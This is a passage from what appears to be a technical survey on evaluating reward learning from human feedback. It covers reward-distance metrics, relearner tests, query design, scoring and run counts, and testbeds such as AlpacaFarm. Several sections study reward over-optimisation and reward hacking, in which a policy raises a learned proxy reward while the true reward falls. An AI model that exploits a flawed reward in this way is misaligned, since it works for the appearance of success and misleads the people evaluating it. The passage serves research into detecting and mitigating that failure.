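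| Reward | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, random and expert mixed | Return of the policy trained alongside | Return of a fresh agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | – | −5.6 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state | 0.572 | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 |
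| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 |

When a learned reward was a small distance from the true reward, a new agent trained on it performed well, including in a second maze with the wall moved. The measured distance can depend heavily on the coverage distribution. Random behaviour rarely reaches the spot behind the wall, so with random coverage the Mirage reward looks closer to the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons does.

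In finite environments, there is also a guarantee that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2D_{\text{EPIC}}/(1-\gamma)$. Here $K$, which is at least 1 and can be huge, measures how badly the coverage distribution underrepresents what the optimal policies do. If rewards are of similar size everywhere, the bound is uninformative unless the EPIC distance is below $1/(8K)$, so it helps little in judging a typical learned reward.

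*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the more practical objection that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. EPIC's standard form pairs states at random, including pairs that no agent could move between, and a neural network's output for an impossible move is arbitrary. EPIC also ignores any constant added to the reward, which is a mistake in tasks where episodes can end early.

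### Swapping one part at a time

The ground-truth run keeps the policy learner and replaces the reward model with the true reward. If the agent still does badly, a better reward model would probably not have helped. On Kitchen-Partial in the earlier table, for example, IQL scored 44.9 with the true reward and about 60 or more with the learned ones. The learner was evidently making poor use of the true reward, so a percentage of the ground-truth score would be a poor measure of the reward model.

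Bakshi and Bose made the same swap in their planner and ran it on the true simulator, so errors in predicting the robot's movements could not affect the result. On HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 with the crowd-trained reward model but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward, so the reward model was at fault. On Hopper, the return fell from 468 to 356 with the learned reward and from 575 to 396 with the true one. The drop was larger with the true reward because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and doesn't foresee that the hopper will fall. Without the swap, a reader would probably have attributed the whole decline on Hopper to the labels.

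In the opposite swap, the experimenter freezes the finished reward model, trains a new agent on it from random starting weights, and scores that agent on the true reward. In the maze, AIRL's own policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the ground-truth run, while fresh agents trained on the same rewards failed. The rewards were apparently adequate for the behaviour of the policies trained alongside them and wrong for other behaviour.

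McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found the same problem in preference learning in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They call the original agent the sampler, since it supplies the segments for comparison, and the new one the relearner. In every run, a simulated Bradley-Terry teacher answered 2,000 queries about HalfCheetah, but the sampler trained for anywhere from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. Samplers that trained for longer performed better, but the relearners trained on the resulting rewards performed worse.

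A benchmark that scored only the sampler would have ranked the longer training higher, even though it gave the less reusable reward. McKinney and colleagues found that after 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between segments with high true reward, while the runs with 1 million steps covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly. They suggest that the reward model overfits to good behaviour and therefore guides an untrained policy badly. This seems plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by adding comparisons of poor behaviour to the 8-million-step runs.

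The design of the reward model also affected the results. In a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside one, the sampler seldom went outside, so the teacher rarely judged anything there. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, although the samplers performed about the same as before. A single network sometimes gives a very high reward to a place it has no data about. Five networks are unlikely to all make this mistake in the same place, so averaging them lowers the mistaken rewards.

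In a smaller grid, longer sampler training did not clearly harm relearners, even though the EPIC distance to the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps. If the reward is meant to train agents in that grid, relearner performance is the better measure. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have simple true rewards and that larger problems may need different remedies.

An experimenter who only needs a policy for the training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward, so the reward doesn't have to work for a new agent. McKinney and colleagues reply that this is learning a policy, with the reward as a training aid, and that people may want to reuse a reward with a stronger algorithm later. A testbed should therefore report relearner scores at least when the claim being tested is about the reward. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared the learned and true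 reward over time and found them reasonably well aligned, but they used runs of the agent trained on that reward, and they list robustness to new dynamics and starting states as unexplored.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use preferences to correct a flawed hand-written reward, and look for its faults while they are still learning the correction. In each round, they train a policy to maximise the corrected reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and update the correction. If the policy has found behaviour whose reward is too high, the teacher sees it. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method matched or beat the methods they compared it with and needed far fewer preferences. Because the last step updates the correction again, an experimenter still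 has to train an agent on the final reward to test it.

A relearner's low true return doesn't show whether the reward model or the policy learner failed, because the relearner may not have maximised the frozen reward. Scoring the ground-truth agent with the reward model helps to settle this. Suppose that agent earns 900 in true reward and 400 in predicted reward, and the relearner earns 300 in true reward. If the relearner's predicted reward is 250, the policy learner missed behaviour that the reward model scores higher. If it is 600, the policy learner succeeded in finding behaviour with high predicted reward, but the reward model gives the worse behaviour the higher score.

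### When the fault lies in the queries

Swap tests are based on the assumption that a fault lies in either the reward model or the policy learner, but in online learning it can arise from their interaction. Freire and colleagues used their diagnostic suite to study such a case in an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method. The implementation's results varied greatly between seeds. The suite's ordinary reinforcement learning baseline, trained on the true reward, came close to the expert's performance in most runs, so the tasks were learnable.

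They traced the problem to the source of the queries. The segments come from the current policy, which is trained to maximise the current estimate of the reward. Suppose the agent has often visited a state worth 5, and the reward model has learned its value. The agent then reaches a state worth 10 that no teacher has judged. The model's prediction there is essentially random, say 1, so the policy learns to avoid the new state. That state then appears in few or no later queries, and the teacher has no chance to correct the prediction, even though the reward model and the policy learner are both doing what they should with the information they have.

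Freire and colleagues tried three repairs, with 15 seeds each:

- Slower policy learning keeps the agent's behaviour varied for longer.
- Random actions, taken 10% of the time when collecting segments for queries, add variety directly.
- An exploration bonus rewards the agent for states and actions that are rare in the queries. A network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network, and its error is large on unfamiliar inputs. It trains only on segments sent to the teacher, so the agent still gets a bonus for behaviour that it has often tried but the teacher has rarely seen.

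All three raised returns on Branching, the task that requires ten correct choices in a row, though slower learning helped only modestly. Random actions help there because they let the teacher see occasional successes. Suppose a policy with no randomness gets nine of the ten choices right, so it never reaches the goal. If it instead acts randomly 10% of the time, it departs from its usual choice 5% of the time. It then reaches the goal with probability $0.05\times0.95^9$, or about once in 32 attempts.

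ProcGoal has the opposite difficulty, because the agent starts at a random place in a large grid and must walk to a nearby goal, so almost every state is new. The exploration bonus did badly there, probably because there was always something unfamiliar to visit. A test on Branching alone would have made the bonus look like a good general solution. Random actions did about as well as the original method or better on every task, which makes them the safest of the three methods.

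The higher returns fit the diagnosis, but they are only indirect evidence that the queries improved. Recording how many queries contain the goal, or the highest true reward in each batch, would show directly whether a repair gave the teacher better queries.

### Detecting over-optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward, here the reward model's output, lowers the true reward. This can begin even when the reward model is partly right. For example, if four plans have predicted returns of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and true returns of 0, 2, 4 and 1, over-optimisation begins with the move from the third plan to the fourth.

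| How the planner chooses | Average predicted return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| all plans equally likely | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| mild preference for high predictions (temperature 2) | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| always the highest prediction | 4 | 1 |

Bakshi and Bose prove a general version. If a planner gives each plan a weight proportional to $e^{\eta\hat J}$, where $\hat J$ is its predicted return, $J$ its true return and $\eta$ the strength of the search, then

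$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb E[J]=\operatorname{Cov}(J,\hat J),$$

with both the average and the covariance taken under the current weights. Harder search keeps helping for as long as predicted and true returns go up together among the plans that the planner currently favours. Correlation over a whole dataset can be high when this one is already negative. A testbed should therefore measure correlation on the agent's latest behaviour as well as on the recordings.

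If the predicted return rises during training while the true return falls, that suggests the reward model has failed. If both fall, the policy learner may have become unstable. The true return alone can't distinguish these failures because it falls in both cases. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) plots the predicted return of an agent that continues training against a frozen reward model. The return observed in the environment stayed low, which the paper interprets as a sign that the reward model did not capture the true reward accurately.

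Some common practices make plots of predicted and true return misleading. Many implementations normalize the reward model's output to average zero during training, so the logged reward may stay flat while the raw prediction rises. Online methods also keep changing the reward model, so predicted returns from different stages are not comparable. To avoid both problems, the testbed can save the policy and the unnormalized reward model at regular intervals. After training, it can score every saved policy on the same episodes with one fixed reward model and with the true reward.

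Choosing the best checkpoint by its true return can also remove the evidence, because that checkpoint comes from before the decline. *CriticHack* (2026), which tests visual reward models on robot tasks, avoids this by always reporting the policy from iteration 40. Its experiments also show why a testbed should use the simulator's state to count each kind of failure. In one, a frozen model scored camera images on whether a robot had opened the middle drawer. One stage of training weighted by those scores raised wrong-object failures from 1 to 7 in 32 episodes. The sample is small, but an overall success rate would not have shown which kind of failure was increasing.

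A real project cannot plot the true return, but it can ask people about the agent's newest behaviour. Bakshi and Bose used 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own candidate plans to estimate the reward model's error and limit how hard the planner searched. On the drawer and a plate-sliding task, this kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return. In their tests a program ranked the pairs by true return, but in a real project a person would have to rank them. If that person has the same bias as the people who trained the reward model, the check will not reveal it.

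## How should results be scored, and how many runs are needed?

A return of 500 may be excellent for one simulated robot and poor for another, so experimenters convert returns to a common scale before averaging them. Lee and colleagues divide by the return of the ground-truth run:

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{J_{\text{feedback}}}{J_{\text{true}}}.$$

Here $J_{\text{feedback}}$ is the average true return of agents trained on feedback, and $J_{\text{true}}$ is that of the ground-truth run. The D4RL datasets come with a different scale, which runs from a random policy to an expert:

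$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{J-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}}-J_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose a random policy earns 100, an expert 900, the ground-truth run 800 and an agent trained on feedback 600. The ratio of the agent's return to the ground-truth run's is 0.75, and the agent's D4RL score is 62.5. The ratio better measures what an experimenter wants to know, how much the agent loses when feedback replaces the true reward. The D4RL score mixes that loss with the weakness of the policy learner. On HalfCheetah-Medium, for example, IQL scored only 48.3 with the true reward, so its score of 43.3 with crowd labels reflects a fairly small loss from the feedback.

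However, the ratio depends on where the reward's zero lies, which is a serious weakness. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of a 1,000-step episode leaves the task unchanged but raises the ratio from 600/800, or 0.75, to 1,600/1,800, or 0.89. The D4RL score stays at 62.5 because the constant cancels. When returns are negative, worse agents get higher ratios. In the maze of Gleave and colleagues, the ground-truth run earned −5.2 and an agent trained on the misleading Mirage reward earned −30.4, which gives the Mirage agent a ratio of 5.8, compared with 1 for the ground-truth run.

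The ratio also stops being useful when training on the true reward fails. Yuan and colleagues trained CQL on expert recordings of a robot hand, once with the true reward and once with a reward model learned from crowd labels. The first two columns of numbers are D4RL scores.

| Dataset | True reward | Crowd labels | Crowd divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-expert (twirl a pen) | −1.41 | 121.14 | −85.9 |
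| Door-expert (open a door) | −0.32 | 102.63 | −320.7 |
| Hammer-expert (hammer a nail) | 0.26 | 117.65 | 452.5 |

The agents trained on crowd labels did well on all three tasks, but two of the ratios are large negative numbers. The average ratio over all nine robot-hand datasets, 6.4, is meaningless. Using raw returns, as Lee and colleagues do, would change the numbers but cause the same problem whenever the ground-truth return is near zero.

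Scripted labels, which come from the true reward, led to a score of 138.3 on pen-expert, so we can't conclude that the crowd's labels contained more information than that reward. CQL evidently failed to use the reward in its original form, perhaps because of the reward's scale.

It seems safest to report the D4RL score alongside the ground-truth run's score, without dividing one by the other. This also limits the damage from errors in the ground-truth scores. In Yuan and colleagues' full results, the ground-truth scores of TD3+BC on the three Walker2d datasets match IQL's to the second decimal, in both mean and standard deviation, so someone probably copied them by mistake. Dividing by these scores would carry the mistake into every method's score.

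### A ranking that depends on the policy learner

Even on a sound scale, the ranking of two reward models can reverse when the policy learner changes. Yuan and colleagues compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that rates each step separately, with a transformer, which takes account of earlier steps in the segment. The table gives average D4RL scores with crowd labels, first across all nine walking-robot datasets and then without Hopper-Medium-Replay.

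| Policy learner | MLP, all nine | Transformer, all nine | MLP, other eight | Transformer, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | **73.29** | 69.09 | 71.56 | **74.90** |
| CQL | 50.14 | **55.65** | **56.19** | 55.98 |
| TD3+BC | 51.86 | **71.76** | 55.11 | **75.55** |

The MLP wins with IQL but loses with the other two learners. A researcher who ran only IQL, which Yuan and colleagues found the most consistent of the three, would have picked the MLP.

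The results in the first two rows depend on a single dataset. On Hopper-Medium-Replay, IQL scored 87.1 with the MLP and 22.7 with the transformer, while CQL scored 1.8 with the MLP and 53.0 with the transformer. Without that dataset, the transformer leads with IQL and the two models are practically equal with CQL. Only the transformer's lead with TD3+BC holds both with and without the dataset.

Yuan and colleagues generally prefer the transformer for its stability and average performance, especially where rewards are sparse. Their crowd results support this fairly well. Across three task families and three policy learners, the transformer has the higher average in eight of nine combinations, though it leads by only 0.2 points in the ant mazes with IQL. With scripted labels, it leads in only four of the nine. On the walking robots with TD3+BC, it is 20 points ahead with crowd labels but 11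 points behind with scripted ones. The preference is reasonable for someone with similar crowd labels, but these experiments don't show that transformers are better reward models for every kind of teacher. A claim about a reward model needs to be tested with at least two policy learners, and preferably two kinds of teacher.

### The interquartile mean and failed runs

One unusual run can distort an average as much as one unusual dataset. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score

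$$0.1,\ 0.8,\ 0.8,\ 0.85,\ 0.85,\ 0.9,\ 0.9,\ 1.0.$$

The mean score of the eight runs is 0.775. Dropping the two lowest and the two highest scores leaves 0.8, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.9, so the interquartile mean is 0.85. The interquartile mean describes a typical successful run better than the mean does.

For a suite of tasks, Agarwal and colleagues pool the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks before trimming, so that a few tasks don't dominate the result. On a benchmark of 55 Atari games, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on one game, James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, almost as much as reaching human level on every game. A few games also dominated the results on Procgen, a set of 16 games, when researchers divided each score by PPO's.

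The median resists such outliers too, but it needs many more runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. With the median, it took about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% one, far more than with the interquartile mean.

However, the interquartile mean hides failures. If the second-lowest run in the example had also scored 0.1, the result would still be 0.85, so a method that fails a quarter of the time can score as well as one that never fails. This matters a great deal when people give the feedback, because a project may be able to pay for only one training run, and its managers would want to know the chance that it fails.

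In a suite, trimming can also remove whole tasks. In the earlier example of three mazes and nine locomotion datasets, if the mazes had the lowest scores, they would be exactly the bottom quarter that the interquartile mean drops. The comparison would then be based only on locomotion datasets, which are the least informative about the reward.

Agarwal and colleagues offer two measures that reflect failed runs. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, usually 1. In the example it is 0.225, and half of that comes from the failed run. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each threshold. In the example, seven of the eight runs score above 0.5.

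Counting failures is simpler still, but the count needs an interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. When all 50 runs of a method reached a certain phase of the task, the 95% interval for the chance that a new run would reach it was 92.9% to 100%. By the same formula, one failure in eight runs is compatible with a failure rate from 2% to 47%, and three successes in three runs show only that the success rate is above about 44%.

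### What can 3, 5, 10 or 15 runs detect?

Any average over a few runs also needs a confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues compute one with the stratified bootstrap. From each task, they draw runs at random with replacement, as many as the task originally had, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the interquartile mean of this new sample, then repeat both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means form the interval.

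To check the method, they drew many small sets from 200 runs of one algorithm and counted how often the interval contained the value for all 200. Ten runs per game were enough for good intervals, while three gave intervals that were too narrow. With 26 games, ten runs per game gave each interval 260 scores. Lee and colleagues use the same software for single environments, where ten runs give only ten scores, so their intervals are probably less reliable. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as a default, but advises experimenters to look at the distribution of scores first, because Student's t interval needs less data when its assumptions hold.

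An experimenter can also work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does this for a standard deviation between runs of 5 points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99. These figures fit the usual formula,

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

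where $n$ is the number of runs per method, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, but an estimate of $\sigma$ from three or five runs is very uncertain. The next table therefore uses Student's t, which accounts for that uncertainty. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points, fairly typical of the harder datasets in Yuan and colleagues' results.

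| Runs per method | Example | 95% interval for one method's mean | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yuan and colleagues | ±25 points | 31 points |
| 5 | Li, Kethireddy and Das | ±12 | 20 |
| 10 | Lee and colleagues | ±7 | 13 |
| 15 | Freire and colleagues | ±6 | 11 |

Going from three runs to five helps most. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for agents that must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) also found that intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. They settled on ten. The survey *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 runs as standard.

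Even ten runs are too few to detect many published differences. On Quadruped with 10% of answers wrong, Li, Kethireddy and Das report that RIME scored 575 with uniform noise and 443 with noise concentrated on similar segments. The standard deviations over five runs were 270 and 134, so the gap of 132 is about one standard error. If the true gap is that large, detecting it reliably would take about 40 runs per setting.

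The standard deviation in the formula must be calculated across complete training runs. Testing one trained agent on 100 episodes measures that agent precisely but does not show how the next run will turn out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same rule to language models, counting many test prompts given to one trained model as repeated measurements of a single run.

In reward learning there is a further complication, because both the reward model and the policy vary between runs. If an experimenter trains $k$ reward models and $m$ policies on each, the standard error of the average is

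$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{km}},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation due to the reward model and $\sigma_P$ the one due to policy training. Let both be 10 points. Fifty policies trained on one reward model have a standard error of 10.1, almost all of it from the luck of that one model. Ten reward models with five policies each, the design of McKinney and colleagues, bring it down to 3.5. Fifty reward models with one policy each would reach 2.0. When all the reward models learn from the same frozen labels, even this leaves out the variation between groups of labellers.

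Pairing runs of different methods can reduce the number of runs needed. In the *Temporal-Causal Inference* experiments, each of a method's 50 runs used the same random seed as the matching run of every other method. The experimenters then averaged the 50 differences between matching runs. If the results of matching runs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. Deep reinforcement learning runs may diverge too quickly for a shared seed to help much. Giving each pair of runs the same set of labels seems more promising, since a lucky or unlucky set then affects both methods.

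More runs do not make up for a narrow choice of tasks. The MLP's lead of 4.2 points with IQL is more than four times the standard error from variation between runs, yet leaving out one dataset reverses the lead. Experimenters should therefore recompute the average with each dataset left out in turn, which requires no extra training.

### Tuning against the hidden reward

Experimenters have to choose settings such as the learning rate before the scored runs. Lee and colleagues optimised every setting of every algorithm separately for each environment. Experimenters usually compare settings by the true return they produce in trial runs. In a testbed for human feedback, this leaks the hidden reward, because a person training an agent on a new task has no true return to tune with. The ranking may still be fair if every method is tuned in the same way, but the scores overestimate how well the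 methods would do in real use.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Tomilin and colleagues varied the clip setting, which limits how far one update can change the policy, in three methods based on PPO. On Point Push, where the agent pushes an object to a goal, the three methods earned rewards of 25 to 34 with the setting at 0.3 and 81 to 82 with it at 0.1. Anyone who tuned only their own method could have reported a lead of about 50 points over an equally good competitor. The survey on differential equations makes the general point that sensitivity to settings makes a method's own contribution hard to isolate.

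Picking the best of many noisy trials also inflates scores. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings of a new method, with three runs each and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. The best-looking setting will score about 11 points above its true level on average. If the researcher reports those same runs and tests a competing method only at its default setting, the new method gets an 11-point advantage by luck. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by using one set of seeds for its 200 tuning trials and another for evaluation. New seeds remove this advantage but don't fix the leak.

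Choosing when to stop training is also a form of tuning. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published scores for the algorithm CURL were its best during training, while those for an older algorithm, DER, were from the end of training. CURL appeared to be better, but DER's best scores during training were far higher than CURL's published scores.

Tuning on some environments and testing on others is one way to stop the leak. The sweep by Tomilin and colleagues suggests that this can work, but that one tuning environment is too few. On Point Goal, a navigation task, the best clip setting for the three methods was again 0.1, although it gained them only about 3 points there. Using that setting on Point Push would have produced the whole improvement. A fourth method, FOCOPS, did best on Point Goal when the bonus that encourages random actions was set to zero, by a margin of 0.6 points. But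 on Reacher Reach, a robot-arm task, setting the bonus to zero cut its reward from 112.9 to 22.8.

Settings borrowed from earlier work can also leak information about the true reward, though this is harder to notice. Yuan and colleagues took their settings from CORL, a library of offline learners designed for the environments' own rewards. This let them avoid tuning on their test scores, but the borrowed settings may suit the true reward better than a learned one.

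A testbed could reasonably fix a group of tuning environments and allow each method the same number of trials there. On the test environments, methods could then adjust their settings using only feedback, which should count towards the budget. Trying 20 settings online with 500 queries each takes 10,000 answers, which is easy to overlook when the teacher is a program.

### One budget or a curve

Which method scores better can also depend on the feedback budget. Suppose method A scores 40 with 100 queries, 60 with 500 and 62 with 2,000, while method B scores 20, 58 and 80. A test with only 100 queries would favour A, even though B scores higher with 2,000. Lee and colleagues therefore propose comparing normalised returns while varying the maximum number of queries.

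Each point on a curve of score against query budget needs its own training runs. Taking the 500-query score from partway through a 2,000-query run would be misleading, because the agent has not finished training on those 500 answers. Comparing two methods at four budgets, with ten runs of each method at each budget, takes 80 runs per environment. If that is too many, it is probably better to use fewer, widely spaced budgets, such as 100, 500 and 2,000, than to cut the ten runs to three.

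How a method spreads its queries over training seems to matter less than the total number of queries. Lee and colleagues kept the total fixed and compared an even spread with schedules that made twice or half as many queries at the start. With a perfect teacher and ten runs, neither schedule gave a large gain in most environments.

Reducing the curve to one number, such as the area under it, can mislead. Tomilin and colleagues do this for reward against training steps, and the resulting ranking differs from the ranking by final reward. The method P3O had the highest average efficiency because it learned early, but it broke the safety limit most during training. Tomilin and colleagues also divide by the best final score among the methods compared, so adding a stronger method would lower the other methods' scores. For feedback budgets, the area also depends on the range of budgets tested. If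 the curves cross, as they do for A and B just above 500 queries, the crossing point is more useful to someone who knows how many answers they can collect.

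## What takes the place of environments when the learner is a language model?

A language model needs no physics simulator to produce behaviour that people can compare. It receives a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and writes an answer, and a teacher compares two answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, so each prompt becomes a separate one-step task. Most parts of a testbed then have a rough counterpart:

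| Simulated control | Language model |
|---|---|
| starting state | prompt |
| segment | answer |
| environment | domain of prompts, such as mathematics, coding or safety |
| ground-truth reward | usually none |
| ground-truth run | usually impossible |

A language model's answer earns a single reward when it is complete, so adding a constant to the reward model's output no longer makes long episodes look better than short ones, as it did in the robot tasks. But nobody can write down the true reward for a letter of condolence, so a scripted teacher has nothing to base its feedback on and the experimenter can't report the true return. Testbed builders first tried two substitutes: a large reward model that stands in for the human, and a group of prompted chat models.

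### A reward model in the role of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how far a policy can be pushed against a learned reward before its true quality falls. This would have taken far more human labels than they could afford, so they built a synthetic version:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, and treated its output as the truth. They call it the gold reward model.
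2. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model always preferred the one it scored higher. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept a tenth for validation.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

They optimised using PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ sampling does not change the policy's weights.

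To measure how far optimisation has moved the policy, they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero if the policy has not changed and large if it now favours answers that it used to write rarely. For best-of-$n$ it is simply $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed

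$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Suppose best-of-$n$ has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. Choosing from 6 answers gives a gold score of about 0.75, and choosing from 150 gives 1, the maximum. Choosing from 22,000 brings the score back to 0.75, although the proxy score keeps rising. This is the over-optimisation described earlier for robot planners.

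Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and lost less to over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times in training did not.

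RLHF for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the learner maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[r(x,y)\right]-\tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $\tau$ setting the strength of the penalty. In the gold-model experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

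A gold model is consistent and cheap, and it can score every checkpoint of every run. But it is a language model of the same design as the proxies, and if they share a mistake, such as overrating confident answers, the experiment treats that mistake as correct. The curves therefore probably understate how far a policy's scores would fall if real people judged it. Gao and colleagues describe their main limitation as a related one, that labels can differ from what the labeller wants.

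*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, extended the curves to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences instead of a gold score, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-$n$ formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall of quality is therefore better established than either formula. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes this rise and fall as a recurring feature of training runs.

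### AlpacaFarm

The gold model's labels are always consistent, unlike those of people, who often contradict themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a testbed that simulates inconsistency both between teachers and within each teacher's judgements. It also supplies an automatic evaluation and working versions of six learning methods, which makes it the closest equivalent of B-Pref for language models.

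Every method starts from LLaMA 7B, a small open model, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. Dubois and colleagues simulated thirteen annotators by giving several OpenAI models different prompts and examples. These annotators choose between the two answers, and a program reverses 25% of their choices at random. A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

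To score each trained model, the same 13 annotators compare it with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. The score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. The program reverses no choices at this stage. Reversing a quarter of them would pull every score towards 50%, turning a win rate of 60% into 55%, for example, without changing the ranking.

Dubois and colleagues then repeated the work with crowdworkers, who provided the comparisons for training and judged the results. The table gives win rates in per cent for the six systems they trained and scored both ways. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-$n$ answers, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer from each pair.

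| System | Simulated feedback and scoring | Human feedback and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| 52,000 demonstrations, no comparisons | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The paper's headline figure is a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results. That figure includes systems such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which scored 79% and 11% in simulation and which almost any evaluator would rank correctly. The correlation is 0.94 for the six systems in the table, only four of which learn from comparisons. Simulation ranked these four in the same order as people did, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This result is encouraging, but four methods are a small test for a simulator meant to rank new ones.

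The simulator predicted the size of the differences less reliably. It scored binary FeedME about the same as the starting model, while people scored it 6.4 points lower than that model. PPO's simulated lead over best-of-$n$ was 1.8 points, about one standard error of either score.

The random reversals in AlpacaFarm's labels also affected how methods ranked. With these noisy labels, as with human labels, win rates rose and then fell as methods pushed the reward higher. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result. Yet the GPT-4 labels agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Simulated labelers can therefore match people's individual choices and still rank methods wrongly because they are too consistent.

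Dubois and colleagues also found that the best settings, including the strength of the KL penalty, differ between simulated and human feedback. Researchers can therefore use the simulator to choose a method but should retune it on human data. The tests cover only single-turn instructions and one 7-billion-parameter starting model, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger models or long conversations.

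### Testing a reward model without training a policy

Training a language model with each reward model takes a lot of compute, so most comparisons of reward models use fixed tests. *RewardBench* (2024) contains prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher, and random guessing is correct 50% of the time. Later tests are designed to reveal particular faults. For example, the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes RM-Bench as a test of sensitivity to small changes in content and resistance to bias from style.

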